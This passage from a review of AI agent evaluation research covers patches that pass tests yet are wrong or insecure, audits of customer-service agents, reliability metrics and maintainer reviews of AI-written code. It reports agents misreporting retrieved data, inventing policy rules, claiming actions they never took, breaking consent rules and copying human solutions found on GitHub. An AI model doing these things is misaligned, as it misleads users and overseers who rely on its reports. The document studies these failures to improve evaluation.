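|---|---|---|
| 7.8% (Wang and colleagues) | All 877 passing patches from three agents | Patches that fail developers' tests outside the changed files |
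| 29.6% (Wang and colleagues) | The same 877 patches | Patches that behave differently from the human fix |
| 28.6% (Wang and colleagues) | 77 of the patches that behave differently | Patches that human inspectors judged wrong |
| 15.7% (Yu and colleagues) | 584 passing patches on 26 under-tested tasks | Patches that fail a new, manually reviewed test |
| 19.8% (SWE-ABS) | 11,041 passing patches on SWE-bench Verified | Patches that fail strengthened tests |

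The 15.7% and 19.8% aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues looked only at tasks already known to have weak tests. Their figure would be far lower across the whole benchmark.

Wu and colleagues trace the same problem in older research on automatic program repair. One study's test generators exposed 51 of 189 patches (27%), while a later study's method exposed 274 of 381 (72%). These rates aren't directly comparable, because the 189 patches included correct ones, which no test should expose, whereas earlier researchers had labelled all 381 as wrong. One of the older generators exposed 143 of the same 381 patches, but even that comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the generators, because the time limits and the treatment of crashes also differed.

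Another difference is whether the agent could use the tests while working. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches had to pass tests written by a language model. Of the 229 that passed, 50 failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After the model revised its patches in response to the generated tests, 251 passed them, but 64 of those failed the hidden tests. The revisions therefore added 8 correct patches, along with 14 that passed the generated tests but failed the hidden ones. A test is a better check on finished work if the agent has never seen the test's results.

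### Earlier and later models on the same tasks

Researchers use static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it, to judge how well a patch is written. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) combined static analysis with measurements of speed and memory use to find out whether newer models write better code as well as passing more tests.

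They ran four models on SWE-bench Lite with the same harness and a spending limit of 50 cents per task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 133 of the 300 tasks and the older Claude Sonnet 4 solved 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also solved 133, and the older DeepSeek R1 solved 79.

Sun and colleagues analysed the passing patches in four ways. They counted how many warnings each patch added or removed in CodeQL, which searches code for patterns linked to security, reliability and maintenance problems. They recorded the largest fall in "Code Health", CodeScene's score for how easy a file is to maintain, among the files each patch touched. They also ran each task's tests five times and averaged the processor time and peak memory use.

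On the 71 tasks that both models solved, patches from Opus, the newer model, were slightly slower than Sonnet's. Across all passing patches, Opus's averaged 10.2 seconds of CPU time and Sonnet's 17.9, but this comparison is misleading because the models solved different tasks and CPU time depends heavily on which project's tests are running. Half of the 62 tasks that only Opus solved came from SymPy, while 57 of the 71 shared tasks came from Django.

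Sun and colleagues therefore based their main results on tasks that both models in a family had solved:

| Measure | Opus 4.6 compared with Sonnet 4 (71 tasks) | V3.2 compared with R1 (56 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL warnings | Same on 66 tasks; no significant difference | Same on 52 tasks; no significant difference |
| CodeScene score | Same on 61 tasks; no significant difference | Same on 45 tasks; no significant difference |
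| CPU time (median difference) | 0.048 seconds more | No significant difference |
| Peak memory (median difference) | 4.5 MiB more, about 2% | 0.5 MiB more, about 0.2% |

The later models solved more tasks but showed no consistent improvement in any of these qualities. The increases in memory use are statistically significant but tiny, and close to the normal variation between runs.

The CodeQL result is weaker evidence than it looks because even a completely consistent improvement could not have been statistically significant. The test uses only the tasks on which two models differ, and the Claude models differed on five. If all five had favoured the same model, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The DeepSeek models differed on four tasks, so the lowest possible probability was about 0.13. The CodeScene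 comparisons had 10 and 11 differing tasks, enough to detect a consistent effect. There, the Claude differences tended to favour the newer model, but they were not significant after Sun and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

The patches were also very short. On the shared tasks, the typical Opus patch changed three lines and the typical Sonnet patch changed six. Patches this small leave little room for duplicated code or badly organised functions, so two models could differ greatly in code quality on larger tasks and still look alike here.

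Matching the tasks also leaves out those that only the newer models solved, which account for their higher success rates. The study doesn't show whether those extra patches are better or worse written. The pairs also differ in more than age, since Opus is a larger and more expensive class of model than Sonnet. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how quality changes over time, though it doesn't support the idea that quality rises automatically with the success rate.

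### Working code that is insecure

Security flaws are a serious kind of hidden fault because software can work perfectly until someone attacks it. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often agents' working code is insecure. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI model and accepting its code with little review.

Zhao and colleagues chose real features that human programmers had once written insecurely and later fixed. They removed each feature from its project and asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention the security risk. Each of the 186 tasks has one set of tests for whether the feature works and another for whether it is secure. The original insecure code had to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, which confirmed that ordinary tests would not have caught the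 flaw.

SWE-agent running Claude Sonnet 4, the agent with the highest success rate, wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but the code was both working and secure for only 11.8% of them. So 79% of its working solutions had a security flaw.

One of those solutions was a password check for Django. Secure code takes about the same time to respond whether or not a password can be checked, even if that means doing unneeded work. The agent's code answered immediately when an account had no usable password, so an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames existed. The functional tests passed because every reply was correct.

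Telling the agent what to avoid helped only a little. The basic instructions already included a general reminder about security. When Zhao and colleagues also named the type of flaw to avoid, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%. When the agent had to identify the likely risks itself, that share rose to 14.5%, but the share of solutions that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%.

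Newer models weren't always more secure, either. Gemini 3 Pro solved far more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on tasks that all the models had solved, 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure on average, compared with 30% for the older model. The result depended on the harness, and with SWE-agent the newer model did better.

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose features that a human programmer had already implemented insecurely, so these figures don't mean that four-fifths of all working AI-written code is insecure. The newest model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, is also about a year old.

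More recent models do well on a related test. In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) inserted security flaws into real projects and asked agents to find and repair them, without saying what or where the flaws were. A repair counts only if it blocks the attacks and the software still works. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of its attempts, and three other models scored within three percentage points of it.

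Agents can therefore now find and fix many flaws when asked to look for them. CWE-bench does not measure whether they avoid creating flaws when asked only for a feature, so it can't show how far the gap in SusVibes has closed. Its results do suggest that having an agent audit finished code as a separate step is a practical remedy.

### The limits of automatic checks

Static analysis measures only signs of quality, and these can mislead. Sun and colleagues also analysed the human fixes for 194 of their tasks. The projects' maintainers had accepted all of these fixes, but CodeQL classed 50.5% of them as making the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. CodeScene classed 19.6% of the human fixes as making the code worse, which was in the same range as its results for the models' patches. A model's patch that adds fewer CodeQL warnings than a human fix is therefore not necessarily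 better.

Combining several such measures into one score requires choosing weights, which the measurements can't determine, and the ranking can depend on that choice. Shah and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, scored four small models on correctness, maintainability, security and speed. A DeepSeek model came first when correctness made up half of the total. When correctness made up a fifth, the top score went to the smallest model, which ran fastest but had fixed only 15% of the bugs.

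Stronger tests avoid some of these problems but still check only what a program does. Static analysis may detect a page of code copied from elsewhere in the project, but it can't determine whether a change belongs where the agent put it or duplicates work a colleague has planned. Maintainers consider such things when deciding whether to merge a patch.

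## Rule-breaking and inconsistency behind successful runs

A stricter test of a finished patch can't show how the agent produced it or whether the agent would succeed again. Some researchers therefore check the transcripts of successful runs for broken rules and false statements. Others give an agent the same task several times and count how often it succeeds. Much of this work uses the customer service tasks of τ-bench.

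### Auditing a run step by step

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user along the way. Its method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, sorts an agent's actions into reads (which retrieve information), writes (which change the database) and messages to the user. An auditor then compares the three with one another and with the company's written policy.

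Suppose a customer asks to move a flight from 5 to 7 March, and the policy sets a $50 fee for the change. The agent looks up the booking, which cost $200, tells the customer about the fee, gets a "yes", changes the date and confirms. Four integrity checks apply to this run:

| Check | What the auditor compares | How the agent could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Data faithfulness | Its messages with the data it retrieved | It says the ticket cost $150 |
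| Policy faithfulness | Its statements about the rules with the written policy | It says that changes are always free |
| Policy compliance | Its actions with the written policy | It changes the booking before the customer agrees |
| Execution consistency | Its claims about its actions with what it did | It says it has changed the date but never does so |

Each check gives 1 or 0. Cao and colleagues add two checks on the quality of service: whether the agent respected the user's stated wishes, and whether it dealt with every direct question. As τ-bench does with its own two checks, they multiply the marks together, including the benchmark's pass mark:

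gated score = task passed × data faithfulness × policy faithfulness × policy compliance × execution consistency × wishes respected × questions answered

The gated success rate is the share of runs that score 1.

In one airline run from τ-bench, a customer named Mei Brown complained about a delayed flight and falsely said she was a Gold member. The agent looked up her account, which listed her as a regular member. She pressed for more compensation, and the agent transferred her to a human colleague with a note describing her as a Gold member. τ-bench passed the run because the agent had looked up the account and left the database unchanged. The audit failed it on data faithfulness. A colleague who trusted the note could have given Brown compensation she wasn't owed.

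### How many successes were corrupt

Cao and colleagues ran each of three models four times on every τ-bench task. GPT-5 was the LLM judge for the six checks and was given the policy, the answer key and the full transcript.

| Model | Retail: success rate | Retail: gated | Retail: corrupt share of successes | Airline: success rate | Airline: gated | Airline: corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
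| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% | 40% | 9% | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral's success rate was 7 percentage points higher than Kimi's, but its gated rate was 11 points lower. Choosing between them by success rate would mean picking the model that broke more rules.

The models also made different kinds of errors. Mistral dealt with 99% of customers' questions on the airline tasks, but it reported data faithfully in only 45% of runs. It once quoted a total of $282 when the prices it had retrieved added up to $542. Kimi more often misstated the rules, such as by inventing a 48-hour window for free cancellation. GPT-5 sometimes promised an action, got the customer's agreement and then didn't carry it out. All three models had perfect scores for tone, so a customer could not have used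 tone to spot the bad runs.

These results also help show whether an agent's failures tend to occur in the same runs. If the six kinds of violation were unrelated to each other and to the database check, multiplying the separate rates would predict the gated rate. On the retail tasks, the predicted rate matches the measured 27% for Kimi and is close for GPT-5, at 55% against a measured 58%. For Mistral, the prediction is 10% against a measured 16%, so its failures overlap more. At least for Kimi and GPT-5, passing the database check therefore seems to have been a poor guide to whether the agent committed violations.

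### How far to trust the audit

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being judged, and it got the best results. Cao and colleagues checked its judgments by reading all 131 airline runs it had marked as corrupt successes, and they confirmed 124 of them, or about 95%. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's own corrupt share on the airline tasks only from 27% to 25%.

But this test measures only precision, the share of reported violations that are real. Cao and colleagues did not report a similar check of the runs that the judge labelled clean, so the test can't show how many violations it missed. A judge that was lenient towards its own model would still pass. If the judge missed violations, the true corrupt shares would be higher than the reported ones. This bias is less likely to affect the reversal between Kimi and Mistral, since neither was the judge.

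The simulation caused some of the reported violations. In one run, a simulated customer named Sophia Taylor wanted to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow her to cancel. The agent refused, found her another flight and asked her to confirm the new booking. She agreed, but her message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, so the agent had no chance to book. The judge recorded this as a failure of execution consistency. Yet the benchmark would have failed the agent for making the booking, because the answer key allowed no change to the database. The agent did commit a real violation earlier in the run, when it tried to transfer Taylor to a colleague after she had refused a transfer.

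The gate also treats all violations as equally serious. One Kimi run failed because the agent said basic economy tickets can't be modified, without mentioning an exception for cabin upgrades, and one Mistral run failed because the agent cancelled a booking for a reason the policy does not accept. The range of 27% to 78% is therefore the share of successes with at least one reported fault, and a company might tolerate some of those faults. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by their operational risk in future versions.

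### Completion under policy

An audit can use programs instead of LLM judges to check whether agents follow rules. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel et al., 2024) contains 375 tasks in which an agent operates a website through a browser. The sites are GitLab (where programmers store code), the back office of an online shop, and a system for managing customer records. Each task comes with rules, 3,057 in all. For example, an agent may have to ask before deleting a record, or keep a new code project private even if the user wants it public.

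Their main measure, completion under policy, is the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking any rules. It works like the gated success rate but has different requirements. Across three agents, the average completion rate was 24.3%, and completion under policy was 15.0%. The agents therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

The completion rate hardly depended on how many rules a task had, but completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one rule to 7.1% on tasks with five or more. Levy and colleagues expect a larger gap between the two rates in practice, because real companies may have dozens of rules in force at once.

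An agent can show a small gap without being careful. The completion rate of WebVoyager, the weakest of the three agents, fell only from 12.8% to 10.3% when runs that broke the rules were excluded. Levy and colleagues say this is because the agent seldom got far enough into a task for the rules to matter.

Programmed checks are consistent and can't favour a particular model, but they are rigid. The program checks whether an agent asked for consent by comparing the agent's message with a required wording, allowing for small differences, so an agent that asks in quite different words could fail. A program would also struggle to recognise a misleading explanation of a refund policy, which an LLM judge can at least attempt.

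The 38% isn't directly comparable with Cao and colleagues' figures, because the tasks and rules differ. Levy and colleagues also counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, and all three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The result is good evidence that completion rates can hide rule-breaking, but it gives little information about how often current agents break rules.

### Running the same task again

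An agent can follow every rule and still owe its success to luck. Two measures describe what happens over k runs of the same task. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of about 66%. With eight runs, pass^k falls to 43%.

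The more useful measure depends on whether someone can pick out a good attempt and discard the rest. A programmer with reliable tests can ask for four patches and keep one that works, so pass@4 is informative. A shop that lets an agent issue refunds can't take back three bad attempts, so it needs a high pass^k.

Researchers have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. Suppose an agent succeeds in five runs out of six. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six runs, and five of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. A simpler calculation, (5/6)⁴, gives 48%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average, because it can count the same successful run more than once.

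### Why averaging over tasks changes the result

The formula p^k applies to a single task. Putting a benchmark's average success rate into it usually gives the wrong answer, because tasks differ in difficulty. Take two agents that both average 90% on 100 tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 90% chance on every task | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Always solves 90 tasks, never solves the other 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

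The right method is to calculate pass^k for each task and then average the results. This average is never lower than the shortcut's figure, and it is higher whenever the agent's success rate varies between tasks.

In Cao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of its attempts at retail tasks. The shortcut gives a pass^4 of 0.79⁴, or 39%, but the measured figure was 58%. GPT-5's pass@4 was 92%, so over four attempts at each task, it solved 58% of the tasks every time, 34% some of the time and 8% never. Its failures were concentrated in fewer tasks than the shortcut implies.

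Requiring good conduct as well as success lowers these figures sharply. GPT-5 completed only 24% of the retail tasks in all four runs without a reported violation, the best result of any model in either domain. Kimi scored 4% on the same tasks and Mistral 3%.

Extra runs can't make up for a small number of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. The correct figure for performance on tasks of that kind was 7.3 points, because the results covered only 20 tasks. Someone who relied on the smaller figure could easily mistake a chance difference between two agents for a real one.

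Developers can also use the two measures to tell whether a model has become more consistent or can do a wider range of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. The success rate rose in all five business areas, for example from 48% to 62% in banking support, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed. They suggest that training mainly made the model more likely to succeed on tasks it could already solve occasionally. If so, the success rate can rise mainly because a model has become more consistent.

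### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues go beyond repeated success. They borrow ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers also want to know how a system behaves under stress and how bad its failures can be. Their twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and use similar amounts of money, time and computing |
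| Robustness | How much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, when data formats change, and when a user rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher for successes than for failures (discrimination), and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | How often an agent keeps within its constraints, and how severe its violations are |

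For outcome consistency, they run each task several times and calculate the share of successes, p. The variance of a pass/fail result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

outcome consistency = 1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

With five runs, an agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. The final score is the average over all tasks.

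An agent that fails every time also scores 1, whereas its pass^k is 0. Rabanser and colleagues designed the metric this way to separate consistency from ability, so it is only useful alongside the success rate. Small numbers of runs also inflate the scores of inconsistent agents. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, its true score would be 0, but it would average 0.2 with five runs per task. A preprint of the paper contained a mistake in this calculation, so figures from early versions need some care.

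### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 τ-bench airline tasks with sound answer keys and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations. They ran each agent five times on every task under normal conditions. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail at random.

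Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. It rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA.

Results were more varied on the separate metrics. Outcome consistency remained modest even in the newest models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some lost accuracy when a user phrased the same request differently.

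Calibration improved in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, a model's ability to tell which of its answers are wrong, showed no clear improvement on GAIA and got worse in some of the newest models. It generally improved on τ-bench, but most models' most confident answers there were still no more accurate than a random selection of their answers. A company could not have relied on those models' confidence to decide which cases to send to a human.

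The slow rise in the overall score partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues built it. Robustness makes up a third of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on two of its three metrics, so they had little room to improve. Robustness is also a ratio, so a weak agent that solves 20% of tasks with or without disturbances gets the maximum robustness score. The lack of clear progress in outcome consistency and in discrimination on GAIA is stronger evidence of slow improvement than the overall score.

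The study also used only one harness per benchmark, and its τ-bench result covers just 26 airline tasks, so each task accounts for almost 4% of that result. An agent that consistently takes the same steps is easier to audit, but someone who wants new ideas from it may prefer variety.

One objection is that models will become reliable as they improve, without separate work on reliability, since an agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfect agent would be consistent, but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

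### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from the overall reliability score. They calculate it as

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Suppose one agent commits a minor violation in 4% of its runs, and another does the most serious kind of damage in 1%. Both score 0.99. Averaging that figure with consistency and robustness would hide the difference even more thoroughly. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat safety as a hard constraint, so that good scores elsewhere can't compensate for rare disasters.

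A record of each violation, with its type and severity, would let a company apply either this measure or Cao and colleagues' gate.

Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models Rabanser and colleagues tested on τ-bench. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones did, which suggests that the corrupt shares Cao and colleagues found may be lower for newer models. How much lower is unclear, because Rabanser and colleagues checked fewer constraints and used a different judge, GPT-4o.

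### Easy questions asked many times

More recent models do much better on single attempts but still differ in consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families, each with four close variants of the same problem.

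Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 times in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be correct.

Small differences on single tries became large ones under this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on 16 tries in a row, although refusals to answer accounted for 4.4 points of its shortfall.

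GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8%. If its errors had been spread evenly across questions, it would have answered about 70% of them correctly on all 16 tries. Its actual score was 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated in a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. A low score on this measure can therefore reflect consistent failure on certain questions as well as erratic behaviour.

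Giving models more time to reason made them more dependable, mostly on text questions. With more reasoning, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for 16 correct answers in a row rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions in general than on these. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, a lower rate than the best models achieved on single tries. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

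The exam tests question answering rather than agents' work. The models had no tools and gave a single reply, because Kelly and colleagues wanted to measure the model without the influence of a harness. An agent that works through many steps has more opportunities to make mistakes, but it may also notice and correct them. The 86% therefore can't be converted into a task completion rate for agents.

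## Expert review of code that passed its tests

Automatic checks can't show whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. The direct way to find out is to have people who know the code review it. METR has done this twice, first with its own staff and then with maintainers. The software company Cognition has since had maintainers write down their standards so that a program can apply them to the code each new model writes.

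### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

In August 2025, METR reported on 18 real tasks attempted by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a library of standard functions for JavaScript, and three from Hypothesis, a testing tool for Python. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, with an average of 1.3 hours. One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji or other characters that a computer stores as several codes. The human version came with 26 tests.

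The agent never saw the tests. METR excluded several runs in which the agent found the human solution on GitHub. Its success rate was 38%, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

METR's staff then checked 15 of the agent's changes for five kinds of fault. They counted a change as mergeable only if it had none of these faults, and no change qualified.

| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
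|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these faults. Of the four that passed, three had three faults and one had four. Many of the faults were easy to fix individually. For example, an agent that has forgotten the documentation can add it when told, but a change has to be free of all these faults to be mergeable.

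METR also estimated how long each change would take to fix. The average was 42 minutes for all 15 changes and 26 minutes for the four that passed, which is about a third of the time the original work had taken. Even the best of those four needed 15 minutes. These figures imply an average of about 48 minutes for the changes that failed, roughly 20 minutes more than for those that passed. METR's staff, rather than the maintainers who had written the originals, made the estimates by comparing each change with the human version.

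The result is best read as a reason to run a larger study, because fifteen changes is a small sample and four is a very small one. If half of all the agent's passing changes were mergeable, a sample of four would still contain no mergeable changes about one time in sixteen. The reviewers also knew they were judging an AI's work, and their verdicts on documentation and readability were matters of opinion. Both projects are large and have strict standards, and METR thinks agents may do better in less demanding ones. METR also used a basic harness and suspects that showing the agent good examples from each project would have helped.

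### Four maintainers and 296 changes

For the larger study, published in March 2026, METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx and one on pytest (a tool for running tests). These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR reused patches that five models had written for the tasks in earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI. The models date from mid-2024 (the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to autumn 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5).

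The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them only to check whether the tests were rejecting good work.

METR uploaded each change to a private copy of the project on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review it as they normally would. They could either accept it or request revisions and give a main reason. They also rated how close the change was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR paid a bonus for reviews that other experts rated highly.

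The maintainers knew that people had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR sent out the work in rounds and included each issue at most once per round, so nobody compared two fixes for the same issue side by side. It found no sign that maintainers became harsher or more lenient when an issue came up again.

The reviews differed from normal ones in two ways. First, the maintainers didn't have continuous integration, the tests and style checks that a project runs automatically on every proposed change, because it doesn't work on old versions of the code. Instead, METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. Second, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

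Overlooking missing tests made the standard considerably easier to meet than in the first study, where all four passing changes had too few tests. The tasks were also smaller, with human fixes averaging about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the first study. Given these differences, it isn't surprising that maintainers accepted some of the agents' changes this time.

### The golden baseline

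Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with their own project's past decisions. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Yet on average they rated these fixes 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at 80% or higher. Their disagreements with the earlier decisions were mostly about finishing touches.

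METR calls this 68% the golden baseline and divides the agents' results by it:

adjusted score = share of tasks with an accepted change / 0.68

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks and maintainers accept 34 of its changes, a gap of 26 percentage points. The same maintainers would accept only about 68 of 100 human fixes. Dividing the agent's 34% acceptance rate by 0.68 adjusts for this and gives 50%, which reduces the gap to 10 points. The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human fixes pass the tests.

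Averaged over the five real models, the adjusted score was 24.2 points below the success rate (standard error 2.7), and the raw score was 34.9 points below it. These gaps imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and that maintainers accepted their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers therefore rejected about six in ten passing changes, or about four in ten after the adjustment. METR's own summary is "roughly half".

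The baseline is uncertain too, because it rests on 47 changes. METR's margins of error don't account for this, so the 24.2-point gap is less precise than they suggest. A 95% confidence interval for the baseline runs from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 30 points, substantial even at the low end.

In one of several alternative calculations, METR counted a change as good enough if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. Under this easier standard, the agents' adjusted scores were still about half their success rates. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest changes, so the large gap there could come from a demanding project or a demanding reviewer.

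### Why maintainers rejected passing changes

When maintainers rejected a change, they chose among three main reasons: it didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. In the first two cases, the tests had missed a bug. The third covers code that works but is wordy or ignores the project's conventions. The share of rejections for each reason varied by model.

| Model | Changes that passed the tests | What the maintainers' reviews showed |
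|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 30 | The fewest passing changes of the five models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted changes than its predecessor, but also more rejections for not fixing the issue |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted changes, but many more that fell short only on code quality instead of failing the tests |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | An improvement mainly in code quality |
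| GPT-5 | 61 | Code quality well below that of the Claude models |

Success rates alone suggest that Claude Opus 4 was a clear improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and that GPT-5 was about level with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the maintainers' decisions support neither conclusion. Opus 4 did make progress, since a working but untidy patch is closer to being useful than a broken one, but maintainers still had almost as many patches to send back.

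### How much the study's limits matter

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write mergeable code. The agents had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. Most of the human fixes in the baseline will have gone through such revisions before the projects merged them, so METR was in effect comparing agents' first drafts with people's final versions. The study measures how often a passing change is ready to merge as it stands. A team that sends comments back to its agent should expect a better result, since an agent told to shorten a function, for example, might do so in a minute.

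Better instructions might also have raised the acceptance rate, since METR thinks prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality and project standards. Epoch AI's harness produced lower benchmark scores than the models' developers reported. METR guesses that a better harness would have raised the success rate and the acceptance rate about equally, but did not test this.

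The unrealistic review conditions could have affected the result in either direction. Without style checks, a maintainer might miss a fault, or reject a change over formatting that a program would normally have caught earlier. The age of the issues affected human and AI changes alike, so the adjustment should remove some of its effect. Blinding is a bigger worry because the human fixes are part of each project's history, and a maintainer who recognised one might have accepted it more readily. This would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse than they were. AI-written code also has recognisable patterns, so a maintainer who distrusted it could often have guessed which changes were AI-written.

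METR also counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. This may overstate the gap, because OpenAI found that many of the benchmark's tests reject correct work. METR checked 31 failing changes across 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. Correcting for that rate barely changed the results, but the 31 changes were not a random sample. METR's and OpenAI's findings are also compatible, since a patch that fails an unfair test may have other faults.

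The objection that the models are old is harder to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out more than a year ago, and The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* notes that stronger models were already available when METR published. According to the same article, Joel Becker, one of the study's authors, thinks even a two- to tenfold shortfall closes quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. That would follow if the quality of agents' code improves as fast as their success rates, but METR's evidence on the yearly trend is too weak to show whether it does.

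### Maintainers' standards as a rubric

Repeating METR's study for every new model would mean paying maintainers each time. With FrontierCode, a benchmark that Cognition released in June 2026, maintainers do most of their work in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote a rubric for each task, listing what a change would need before they would merge it.

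Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a coding agent called Devin and trains its own coding models, which it ranks against competitors' models on the benchmark.

An agent receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, along with a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. One objection to METR's study, that its agents didn't know the project's rules, therefore doesn't apply here. The agents must also write tests, a requirement that the maintainers in METR's study agreed to overlook.

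Most of the grading is automatic:

| What the rubric covers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Whether the change works | Runs hidden tests, sometimes after adapting them to the agent's solution |
| Whether it breaks other code, and whether it builds and passes style checks | Runs the project's own commands |
| Whether the agent's own tests are any good | Runs them against the unfixed code, where they have to fail |
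| Whether the change stays within the task | Applies limits on files, number of lines and sometimes location |
| Code quality | Has an LLM judge compare the change with a written criterion |

Running the agent's tests against the unfixed code shows which ones can't detect the bug, because they pass both before and after the fix. But failing on the old code is only a minimum requirement. When the task is to add a new function, any test that calls it, however little it checks, will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist yet.

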